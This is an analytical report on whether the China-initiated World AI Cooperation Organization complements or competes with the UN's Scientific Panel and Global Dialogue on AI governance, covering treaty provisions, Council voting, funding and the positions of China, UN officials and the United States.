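# Whether the World AI Cooperation Organization complements or competes with the UN's work on AI governance

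## What the UN has built to govern AI

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental body outside the UN system. At China's initiative, 29 countries founded it by treaty in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. By then the UN had two AI bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue). Whether WAICO complements or competes with the UN's work depends in good part on what those two bodies can do, and on what states wanted from the UN but have not yet received.

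### The Advisory Body's diagnosis

The UN track began in October 2023, when Secretary-General António Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of 39 experts from 33 countries, for twelve months. The experts were chosen from more than 2,000 nominations and served in a personal capacity, not as delegates of their governments. Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), describes a "global governance deficit" and traces it to gaps in representation, coordination and implementation.

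*Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report of the UN's advisory body on AI, reports which states had joined seven AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the G7 ministers' statement and the Bletchley Declaration of 2023. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined all seven. Another 118 countries had joined none, and 92 of those belong to the UN's African and Asia-Pacific groups. The choice of initiatives explains some of this exclusion, since the G7 and the G20 admit only their own members and the count omits UN texts. The count still gives a fair picture of which states had been writing AI principles outside the UN.

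On coordination, the experts feared that separate initiatives would split the world into "disconnected and incompatible AI governance regimes". On implementation, they found that compliance often depended on goodwill. A new organization such as WAICO could ease the representation problem by giving excluded countries a seat, but it could also worsen the coordination problem by adding another regime.

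The experts also considered whether the world needs a new international AI agency and decided not to recommend one for the time being. They wrote that the case for an agency with powers of reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement "has not been made thus far", and states had shown little interest in an expensive new organization. They thought the comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency was limited, because nuclear weapons are expensive to build and difficult to hide, and weaponized AI would be neither. But they named developments that might change their judgement, such as the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control, or that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state. Less than two years later, 29 states set up a new organization, though not necessarily with the powers the experts had considered.

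### What states took up

In September 2024, the same month as the report, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation annexed to their Pact for the Future. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, provides the text of the compact's AI chapter in *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*. The chapter follows some of the Advisory Body's seven recommendations more closely than others.

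| Recommendation | What the Advisory Body had in mind | What states put in the Compact's AI chapter |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scientific panel | Independent experts issuing an annual survey, quarterly digests and ad hoc reports on new risks | A commitment to establish it |
| 2. Policy dialogue | A twice-yearly meeting to share practice, build common understandings and report serious AI incidents voluntarily | A commitment to start it, with no set frequency and no incident reporting |
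| 3. Standards exchange | A register of definitions and of standards for evaluating AI systems | A call on standards bodies to collaborate |
| 4. Capacity development network | UN-affiliated centres offering training, computing power and data | Encouragement of partnerships and use of existing mechanisms, but no network |
| 5. Global fund for AI | Pooled money and in-kind help for countries that lack the basics | A request to the Secretary-General for voluntary financing options |
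| 6. Global AI data framework | Shared principles and model agreements for training data | No framework, only support for representative data sets |
| 7. AI office in the Secretariat | A small office to hold the other pieces together | A request for a proposal for an office coordinating digital work in general |

States agreed immediately to study AI and hold talks on it, but postponed the two items that needed substantial funding. The office does exist as the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, whose remit covers all digital cooperation. It shares the Global Dialogue's secretariat with ITU, UNESCO and Guterres's executive office.

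### The fund and the network

In UN usage, capacity-building means helping countries gain the skills, computing power, data and institutions they need to use and govern AI. In July 2025, UN Secretary-General Guterres answered the request for financing options with *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). He sorted countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" to "AI developers", and argued that those at the bottom find it extremely hard to raise money from private investors. A fund with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion could lift a group of them by one tier in two to four years. In practice, moving up a tier means gaining a national strategy, basic computing facilities in universities or ministries, some pilot projects and a small pool of trained people.

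All of the funding would be voluntary. Governments and philanthropies would supply the core, and Guterres suggested that technology platforms could also donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of relevant transactions, donors could back bonds with long-term pledges, and creditors could cancel debt in return for investment in AI. He also saw a danger that, as funding announcements multiplied, funds would duplicate each other's work and compete. To address this, he proposed a coordination platform for funders and invited states to create centres for exchange and cooperation and offer them to a UN-supported network. That wording allows for centres run by individual states within a UN framework, which is one way WAICO could complement the UN's work.

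There has been little progress since then. The UN's tracker for this commitment, *Objective 5.9*, lists only one milestone, the submission of Guterres's report, which is marked "completed". At the AI summit in India in February 2026, he was still calling for the fund's creation, now with a target of $3 billion, according to UN India's *India AI Impact Summit*. He added that he was pleased with states' response to his call for a Global Network for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building. Pledges to the fund may have come in since, but in September 2026 the chairs of the Global Dialogue were still saying that the world needs sustained investment.

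### Resolution 79/325

States took eleven months after the Compact to agree on how the Panel and the Dialogue would work. The UN General Assembly adopted the terms without a vote on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). No state, including the United States, insisted on a vote, but that does not mean that every state liked the text.

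The Secretary-General proposes 40 members for the Panel after an open call with published criteria, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. The list must balance regions and genders. UN employees may not serve, and candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests and continue to do so after appointment. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, so neither the United States nor China can hold more than two of the 40 seats. The nationality limit was added after the fourth revision of the draft of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, which limited only shared affiliations.

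The Panel must submit one summary report a year to the Assembly, plus thematic briefs where its members see a need. It synthesizes existing research, and the report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Members may set out how serious a risk is and the evidence on ways to reduce it, but they may not tell governments what to do. They also have no right to demand data from companies or states.

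The Global Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alongside another UN event, alternating between Geneva and New York. Governments attend with companies, civil society and researchers. Two Co-Chairs, one from a developing and one from a developed country, write a non-binding summary afterwards. The Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue must also hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities, as an input to a review of the Compact. The draft had provided for intergovernmental negotiations on a declaration, but the final text provides only for consultations and does not mention a declaration.

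The Panel and the Dialogue must also stay within the non-military domain. They may not take up AI-enabled targeting or AI in nuclear command systems, both of which Guterres warned the Security Council about on 24 November 2026 (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He wants separate negotiations on a binding instrument for autonomous weapons.

### The first reports and the first meeting

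The Assembly appointed the Panel's members in February 2026, with the United States voting against. They were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist. The members first met in person in Madrid in April, and the Panel published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July.

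The Panel's central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. The Panel also said that governments need scientific evidence to act well, but may miss their chance to act if they wait for conclusive evidence. Its findings cover seven domains, including economic effects, security, human rights and child safety. The Panel does not recommend policy, mainly because the Assembly's mandate does not allow it to. But Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* summarized the 59-page report as a warning that the benefits will be unequal unless governments invest in infrastructure, skills, governance and cooperation, which comes close to policy advice.

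The Panel presented the report in Geneva, where the Global Dialogue held its first session on 6 and 7 July 2026. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, reports delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and more than 3,000 participants in all. Speakers at the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* had put participation above 4,000. The number of delegations matters more, because it shows that the UN has done what its advisers asked, at least on representation. Only 75 UN members had joined any of the seven initiatives in the Advisory Body's count, so even if all of them went to Geneva, 80 or more of the delegations must have come from countries that had joined none.

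The sessions covered AI's opportunities and social implications, the divide between countries with and without AI capacity, international cooperation on governance, and human oversight of AI systems. In the consultations that preceded them, organizations and individuals sent more than 1,500 written submissions. ITU reported that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This ranking deserves some caution because self-selected respondents are not a representative sample and the press release does not give the number of governments that replied, but it fits the rest of the record. Capacity-building is what governments most want from AI cooperation, and it is the least-funded part of the UN track. An organization that could deliver training and computing power would be meeting a demand that the UN has acknowledged but not yet satisfied.

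Estonia's ambassador Rein Tammsaar, one of the two Co-Chairs, had hoped that Geneva would "spark AI's San Francisco moment", an allusion to the conference that founded the UN in 1945. The Co-Chairs' summary of September 2026 is more modest. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they saw views converging on four points: AI could help development if countries build capacity and weigh the risks, divides in computing power and skills need to be closed, human rights and children in particular need protection, and no one government or company can govern AI alone. Few governments would object to any of these. But views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", according to a passage from the same summary quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*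 (2026), and WAICO puts the institutional form in question.

### How far the mandate reaches

Neither UN body can make binding rules. The General Assembly cannot legislate for states on AI, and it asked the Panel to assess and the Dialogue to discuss. It also gave them little funding. Secretariat support has to come from existing resources, and anything further from voluntary contributions. In his November speech, as reported by Xinhua, Guterres urged states to use both bodies to work towards common baselines for the most advanced AI systems and a risk framework with independent oversight. States could agree on the baselines and the framework in the Dialogue, but they would have to create the oversight elsewhere.

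Under paragraph 5 of the UN General Assembly's text, the Dialogue is annual, with no end date. Paragraph 6 lists only Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027 as the places where it will "initially" meet. The New York session will take place on 3 and 4 May 2027, with Co-Chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Under paragraph 12, the continuation of both bodies' terms of reference "may be considered and decided upon" at the high-level review of the Compact, which the Center on International Cooperation dates to September 2027.

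One more session of the Dialogue is scheduled, and later ones probably depend on a decision that states have not made. If they decide nothing, a government that wants the Dialogue to continue could argue that the clause making it annual still applies. The Panel members' three-year terms last until early 2029 if they began in February 2026, but the review could change or end the Panel's mandate well before then.

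## What WAICO's founding treaty sets up

WAICO's survival depends on governments ratifying its founding treaty, while the survival of the UN's Panel and Dialogue depends on a General Assembly review. The treaty needs three ratifications to enter into force. By November 2026, 38 states had signed it, but only China and Russia were confirmed to have approved it domestically.

### From proposal to signature

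Xi Jinping, China's president, launched the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. In this short statement of principles, China supported talks within the UN framework on an international institution to govern AI, but it later founded WAICO outside the UN.

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO on 26 July 2025, at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). At the same conference, China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan, whose 13 points cover matters such as data, standards, energy use and capacity-building. The plan also backed the UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue, whose terms the General Assembly adopted a month later.

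Xi promoted the idea at the APEC leaders' meeting in South Korea that November. By June 2026 China was stepping up preparations and inviting all parties to join, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). The signing on 16 July came ten days short of a year after Li's speech. UN members had taken almost as long just to agree on terms for the Panel and the Dialogue, though many more governments had to agree.

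Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean, analyzed the treaty article by article for the International Law Blog in August 2026. He describes WAICO as a project "devised and so far executed by one state". The treaty was signed quickly, which fits that description but does not show how much the other signatories changed the draft.

### Signatories and ratifications

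The first 29 signatories were China, Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, 10 African states (including Kenya and South Africa) and 12 other Asian states (including Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan), according to MITSMR Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. No G7 government signed. But Brazil, China, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa belong to the G20, which has its own AI principles, so earlier initiatives had already included some of WAICO's signatories.

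CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) lists eight more states that signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. They brought the number of signatories to 37. On 9 November, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun put the number of founding members at 38, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

The term "founding member" overstates the status of most of these states. A government that signs a treaty subject to ratification commits only to not defeating the treaty's purpose in the meantime. It owes no contributions and has no vote until it ratifies and the treaty enters into force.

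The Standing Committee of China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, Guo said that China was the first state to ratify and described WAICO as still in preparation, so it had no Council or Secretariat at that date.

Russia followed on 18 November, when its government published a decree accepting the treaty. In treaty law, acceptance has the same effect as ratification. Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed the decree, and the foreign ministry was to notify the Chinese government (Kazakov, 2026, *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*). A domestic decision to accept a treaty does not bind a state internationally until the state formally communicates it. China appears to be the depositary, the government that collects these notices.

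As of mid-November, the treaty needed one more ratification to enter into force. If a third state has ratified since then, it may already be in force. Otherwise, WAICO has 38 signatories but legally has no members.

### Purposes and functions

Article 2, as Magliveras summarizes it, lists four purposes. WAICO is to develop and apply AI in a human-centred way that makes it available to all, expand international cooperation in a fair and non-discriminatory environment, narrow the AI divide by making technologies and services more accessible, and address AI's risks collectively. Article 3 confines this work to civilian AI, the same limit that the General Assembly set for the Panel and the Dialogue. It then lists six functions:

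- running a platform that matches supply and demand among member states;
- strengthening cooperation on capacity-building;
- aligning and coordinating AI development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and sharing good practice;
- strengthening cooperation in science and technology, including on open-source AI;
- promoting global AI governance and "convergence" with the process within the UN framework;
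- cooperating with other international organizations.

WAICO is closer to a development agency combined with a forum for coordinating policy. Its founding treaty does not provide for monitoring, verification or enforcement, so WAICO is not the kind of agency that the UN's Advisory Body considered and put aside.

Chinese officials have put the development work first. Three days after the signing, Sun and Zhou reported the organization's three priorities in the Xinhua article *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026). The first is capacity-building through training, technical cooperation, joint research and policy exchanges. The second is matching supply and demand, with practical projects and shared open-source development. The third is support for the UN, including work to implement the Global Digital Compact. Sun and Zhou also reported that membership would not affect a country's cooperation with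 others or unnecessarily constrain its AI development.

The matching platform has no close counterpart in the UN track. A ministry that wanted a system for reading chest X-rays, for example, could use it to find a supplier in another member state. China would probably be the supplier in most matches. Its core AI industries were worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Few other signatories have much to export. This gives China a commercial interest in the organization's most practical function, though it does not make the help less useful to the countries that receive it.

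The third function, "aligning" governance rules, is the most open-ended. It could mean comparing national laws at a workshop or agreeing on a common text before the members negotiate elsewhere. Magliveras's list of the functions leaves that choice to the Council.

### What "convergence" with the UN means

The word "convergence" does not specify which side should move towards the other. WAICO could arguably promote convergence either by aligning its members' policies with whatever states agree in the Global Dialogue, or by developing rules first and then encouraging the UN to adopt them. The phrase "the process within the U.N. framework" is also vague, since it names neither the Panel nor the Dialogue. That may be sensible given that both face a review in 2027, but it means that WAICO has no duty towards any particular UN body.

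The clause also does not make WAICO part of the UN system. The ITU and the World Health Organization are specialized agencies of the UN because each has an agreement with the UN's Economic and Social Council under Articles 57 and 63 of the UN Charter. Such agreements typically provide for reports to the UN, representation at each other's meetings and coordination with other agencies. WAICO could not conclude one before it legally existed, and the treaty does not require it to seek one afterwards, at least in Magliveras's account.

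*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an "independent" organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. This commits WAICO to those aims but gives the UN no authority over its decisions. WAICO's sixth function, cooperation with other organizations, allows for a formal link to the UN later. Sun and Zhou reported that the members would explore cooperation with the UN, which suggests that no arrangement was in place at the signing.

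WAICO's members are still bound by the UN Charter, and under Article 103 their Charter obligations prevail over those in any other treaty, including WAICO's founding treaty. This offers little protection to the UN's work on AI, because the General Assembly's AI resolutions are recommendations. A WAICO decision that conflicted with the Dialogue's conclusions would be awkward for the UN but would not breach the Charter.

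Magliveras suggests that WAICO could influence the UN's work in two ways. If WAICO produced firm rules, the UN could find it hard to exclude it from the Dialogue. And if the Scientific Panel had to draft a legal instrument, it could end up relying heavily on WAICO's work. The first point is plausible, because the Dialogue already admits many participants besides governments. The second would require giving the Panel new powers, since it is not currently allowed even to recommend policy.

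### The Council and its voting rule

WAICO has two main organs, a Council and a Secretariat, and the Council can create subsidiary bodies. All member states sit in the Council, which makes the decisions and elects a Chairperson at its annual plenary session "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". The treaty does not define the Chairperson's powers, and Magliveras expects the Council to do so in its rules of procedure.

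Under Article 7, the Council can make decisions only when two-thirds of all member states are present. It decides by consensus, which in diplomatic practice means that no member formally objects. If every effort to reach consensus fails, the members can vote, and a proposal passes if two-thirds of those present and voting support it.

If all 29 original signatories had ratified, 20 members would have to attend, because two-thirds of 29 is 19.3. If exactly 20 attended and all voted, a proposal would need 14 votes, because two-thirds of 20 is 13.3. The same arithmetic gives the figures for a Council of three members and for one of all 38 signatories.

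| Member states | Needed for a quorum | Votes to pass, if only a quorum attends | Votes to pass, if all attend | Votes to block, if all attend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

These figures assume that nobody abstains. International bodies usually treat a member that abstains as present but not voting, so abstentions reduce the number of votes needed. Magliveras writes that 13 votes would be enough with 29 members and a single vote with three, which is possible only with abstentions. With 20 members present, 13 votes are enough if at least one abstains, and with two present, one vote is enough if the other member abstains.

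China has no veto under this rule. Like any member, it can prevent consensus by objecting, but if the Council then votes, with all 38 signatories present and voting, China would need 12 others to block a proposal and 25 to pass one. China has a stronger formal position in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which it also initiated, because it holds a little over a quarter of the votes there, enough to block decisions that require a three-quarters majority.

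China will probably have much more influence in practice than its one vote in 38 gives it. It proposed the organization, hosts the Secretariat and is leading the preparations. It will probably also supply much of the technology and training, which gives governments that hope to receive them a reason not to vote against it. None of this guarantees China a majority. Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa have their own AI policies and diplomatic interests, and a bloc of 13 among the 38 members is plausible.

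The early months could matter more than the eventual rule, because the treaty needs only three ratifications to take effect. The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency required 18, including at least three of five named powers. If WAICO starts with China, Russia and one other state, any two of them will form a quorum and can decide for the whole organization. Magliveras warns that this would turn WAICO into a bilateral arrangement. The other two members could also outvote China, though that seems unlikely with Russia as one of them.

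A Council of that size would adopt the rules of procedure and the financial regulations, set the scale of contributions and rule on applications to join. States that ratified later would inherit those choices and would need a consensus or a two-thirds majority to change them. China has a reason to hold back, since rules written by two or three governments would make the organization less attractive to the others. China could wait for more ratifications before calling the first session, or the first members could adopt only provisional rules.

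### Membership, money and withdrawal

Article 10 opens membership to all states, with no conditions on their laws, political system or technical level, and the Council approves applications. Magliveras doubts that European Union countries will apply, because they already have the EU's AI Act. But China regulates AI too, so having its own law shouldn't be much of an obstacle to a state joining. Distrust of a China-led body is probably a better explanation.

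WAICO's members will owe annual contributions, whereas the UN's two AI bodies depend on existing resources and voluntary gifts. Article 9 bases the scale on the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for postal services, which has ten classes and an additional one for the least developed countries. The Council may also consider a member's level of development and capacity to pay. The treaty does not set the amounts, so it is too early to say whether the contributions will pay for much more than a Secretariat.

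WAICO may also accept contributions from governments, international organizations, companies and individuals. The Council must approve each contribution, and none may distort the organization's purposes or functions. Under these rules, a Chinese AI company could pay for training courses, or the Chinese government could give far more than its assessed share. A third source is "lawful revenue generated from cooperative projects", which Magliveras takes to mean that WAICO could sell services to members and non-members.

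A member can leave by giving at least a year's written notice under Article 17, but it must still pay what it owes. A government that came to see WAICO as a vehicle for Chinese policy could therefore leave in about a year, though it would lose any training or computing power it had come to rely on.

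## How China, UN officials and the United States see it

The treaty does not settle how WAICO will work with the UN, and the Council, which could decide this, has not yet met. Until it does, officials' statements are the best available evidence of what governments intend. Chinese officials present WAICO as support for the UN. UN officials have welcomed it but insist that AI governance belongs at the UN. The US government opposes global governance of AI by any organization, so it sees no need to reconcile WAICO with the UN's work.

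### China: the UN as "main channel"

Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, set out China's position on 31 July 2026 at a UN headquarters briefing that his mission organized for more than 70 countries and international organizations. He called the UN "the main channel and the main platform for global governance on AI". China Daily (2026) reported that WAICO would complement and reinforce the UN's work through capacity-building, policy dialogue, technical cooperation and AI applications.

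Other Chinese officials have taken the same position. Ambassador Jia Guide told the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 July that all parties should uphold the UN as the main channel and focus on capacity-building, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). On 17 July, Foreign Minister Wang Yi told Guterres that WAICO was founded to advance AI that benefits humanity, to help the Global South keep pace, and to support the UN "in playing its primary role" on AI, according to the ministry's *Wang Yi Meets with U.N. Secretary-General António Guterres* (2026). China would suffer some diplomatic harm if it openly abandoned a position that it has repeated to so many governments.

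The case for WAICO is based on what developing countries lack. At a Security Council debate in September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu warned against AI governance becoming "a game of the club of wealthy nations", and in Shanghai Xi Jinping called WAICO a response to the call of the Global South. The UN advisers' count of countries left out of earlier initiatives supports Ma's complaint. If China pays for training and computing power that the UN cannot afford, many countries will benefit at no loss to the UN.

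China will offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes over five years, according to CGTN's *World AI Conference* (2026). If China divided the places evenly among about 130 developing countries, each would get seven or eight a year. That could help a small ministry, but it would not close the skills gap. China could also provide the places without WAICO, so the pledge is better evidence of China's willingness to help than of what the organization will add.

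Fu's list of functions, as China Daily reported it, leaves out the most sensitive one in the treaty, which is aligning members' governance rules and technical standards. It does include policy dialogue, which the General Assembly assigned to the Global Dialogue.

The chair's statement from the Shanghai conference, published by Jiemian as *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), is similarly ambiguous. It backs the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel "in playing their due roles" and expresses concern about fragmented governance. It also proposes that states consider international trade rules for AI and recognize each other's standards, but it doesn't name a forum for either. China could pursue both through the UN system, WAICO or existing trade and standards bodies.

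### What developing countries hope to get

Pakistan was one of the first signatories. Its UN ambassador, Asim Iftikhar Ahmad, said at Fu's briefing that developing countries need the data, computing capacity, models and tools to develop and adapt AI themselves, as well as access to finished products. WAICO's matching platform would meet that need only if it provided technology that Pakistani engineers could modify.

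Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, expressed a similar wish in Shanghai: "No country should remain only a consumer of artificial intelligence." *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, published by the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, quotes the line. Tokayev also said that WAICO could become a leading international institution shaping the future of global AI, Xinhua reported. This ambition is larger than Fu's, and if WAICO fulfilled it, the organization would be hard to describe as a supplement to the UN.

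Moses Jeres, a counsellor at Zambia's UN mission, said computing power remains the main constraint for most African countries. They have the talent and ambition, he said, but lack computing infrastructure, good data and comparable standards. He called China's commitments on computing access and standards "of real consequence".

Jeres's remarks show interest in what China is offering, but it is unclear whether Zambia has signed the treaty. Zambia was not among the countries that signed in late July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), though it could be one of the ten African states among the original signatories.

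China hosted the briefing and a Chinese state newspaper reported it, so the praise is not a representative sample of opinion. Still, the speakers' priorities match those of the governments in the UN's own consultations, which put capacity-building first. The speakers could be enthusiastic about WAICO without wanting to move rule-making out of the UN.

### Guterres and Gill: a welcome with conditions

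Guterres attended the Shanghai conference and witnessed the signing on 16 July. In his speech the next day, he praised Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative as a strong message of Chinese commitment and leadership, and called WAICO "its natural development". He then turned to the Global Digital Compact, said that every nation needs a seat at the table, and added, "The table has now been built through the Global Dialogue on AI Governance," according to the UN's text of the speech (Guterres, *Secretary-General*, 2026).

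In his speech, Guterres presented WAICO as the product of a Chinese initiative and the Global Dialogue as the place where every country already has a seat at the table. Xinhua's report included his sentence about the seat but omitted the one identifying the table as the Global Dialogue, so a reader could easily think he meant WAICO.

He called China's open-source strategy "an enormous global success" and credited China with helping to advance the General Assembly's first resolution on AI capacity-building. But he also wanted some of the effort to go through UN channels, and he asked his audience to support two UN projects that overlap with WAICO's work. One is the UN's capacity-building network, for which more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres. The other is the Global Fund for AI, for which he promised to put forward recommendations soon.

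In the Chinese foreign ministry's warmer account of his meeting with Wang, Guterres spoke highly of the decision to set up WAICO and said the UN was ready to support it "in playing an important role". He may well have said this, but he made no such promise in the published speech.

Amandeep Gill, Guterres's technology envoy, stated the reservation more directly at Fu's briefing two weeks later. He praised the Shanghai conference as a significant step towards making capacity-building an international priority, but said that different initiatives should complement each other and that the UN should keep its central role as the "inclusive home" of AI governance. Golestan Radwan, the chief digital officer of the UN Environment Programme, made a similar point in Shanghai. She told CGTN that the world needs more cooperation on AI but that the UN also has a lot to contribute, and offered her agency's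 help on environmental issues.

UN officials can welcome WAICO as an organization that trains people and supplies technology, and still want governments to discuss risks and rules in a forum open to every state. On that view, WAICO becomes a problem only if its members settle governance questions among themselves and bring a finished position to the UN.

Diplomacy probably explains some of the warmth too. Guterres serves the UN's member states, 38 of which have signed the treaty. China supports his AI bodies, which the United States opposes. He had little to gain from criticizing WAICO at its launch, so the praise is weak evidence of what UN officials privately expect of it. Their insistence on the UN's role is better evidence, because they voiced it in front of their Chinese hosts.

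### The call for a framework within a year

On 23 November 2026, Guterres asked for something more ambitious than either organization now provides. At a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, he urged UN member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he also said countries need independent ways to evaluate powerful AI systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses.

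He suggested that countries start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). "We must ensure that our ability to govern the technology evolves just as quickly," he said in The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). WAICO could not provide this oversight under its present treaty. If states built the framework at the UN, the division of labour that Gill wants would become much clearer. WAICO could then help its members learn to test AI systems and meet the common requirements.

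The summit also showed that WAICO will not be alone in offering computing power. Participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give countries access to shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips on which most AI systems run. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, which is close to what Ahmad and Tokayev want from WAICO.

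Guterres will leave office before his deadline, when his term ends on 31 December 2026. As of 4 December, the Security Council had not agreed on a successor. In the straw poll of 30 November, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, the UN's trade chief, led with 11 votes of encouragement, but two permanent members discouraged her candidacy. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates had eight, and one permanent member discouraged her candidacy, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026).

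Nobody yet knows what the next Secretary-General thinks of WAICO. Two candidates mentioned AI in their August hearings, but only in general terms. Olara Otunnu of Uganda promised to harness its opportunities, and Ivonne A-Baki of Ecuador promised to safeguard human dignity, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly holds dialogues with candidates for next secretary-general* (2026). China and the United States can each veto a candidate, so every candidate has a reason to avoid taking sides on WAICO before the vote.

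### The US case against global governance

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration supported cooperation among "likeminded nations" but complained that too many international efforts promoted burdensome regulations and vague codes of conduct, or had been influenced by Chinese companies seeking to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. One of the plan's policy actions is to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies.

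At a Security Council debate in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI and offered to help partners build "sovereign AI ecosystems" on American infrastructure. The United States was alone in its opposition at the debate and stayed away from the launch of the Global Dialogue the next day, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power Shifts*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

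Kratsios told the AI summit in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He named the Global Dialogue as one of too many forums that "maintain a general atmosphere of fear", according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). He said that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies from competition and keeps developing countries from taking full part in the AI economy. He also warned that centralized control in the name of safety increases the danger of governments using AI for tyranny.

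Developing countries might well find the economic argument appealing. Most of them need technology and investment sooner than they need new rules, and badly designed rules could raise their costs. But the argument doesn't apply well to the UN's two bodies, because neither can regulate anyone. The complaint about Chinese influence also has limited force against the Scientific Panel, which caps the number of members from any one country. It applies better to WAICO, which China founded and hosts.

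The US position on the UN bodies hardened. The United States let their terms pass without a vote, but voted against appointing the Panel's members in February 2026. It still attended the Geneva session in July. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office, spoke there about adoption, economic growth and deploying AI in ways that preserve liberty. Sending an adviser let the United States take part without lending the Dialogue much political weight.

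On 1 June 2026, Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, described the White House as "highly skeptical" of supranational bodies that try to govern, but he saw potential benefits in coordinating with other countries on "real-world harms". His examples were cybersecurity threats, risks to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'*. He added that the administration had not made a final decision.

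The incident-sharing that Guterres proposed in November could cover some of these harms. The disagreement is mostly over who would run the arrangement and whether it would have authority over states. The United States could share information about AI-enabled cyberattacks with allies, or even with China, without accepting a UN framework.

Earlier US administrations supported international work on AI. The United States endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019, during Trump's first term. Under President Biden, it signed the Bletchley Declaration and led a General Assembly resolution on AI. Current policy could therefore change with the next administration in January 2029, but the UN will review its two AI bodies well before then.

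### Pax Silica and the draft letter

The US alternative to global governance is a set of partnerships built around American technology. The main one is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals. The non-binding *Pax Silica Declaration* describes a reliable supply chain as "indispensable to our mutual economic security". The seven founders were the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Ten more partners, including the EU and Germany, joined at a summit in Washington in June 2026, and by October there were 25 signatories.

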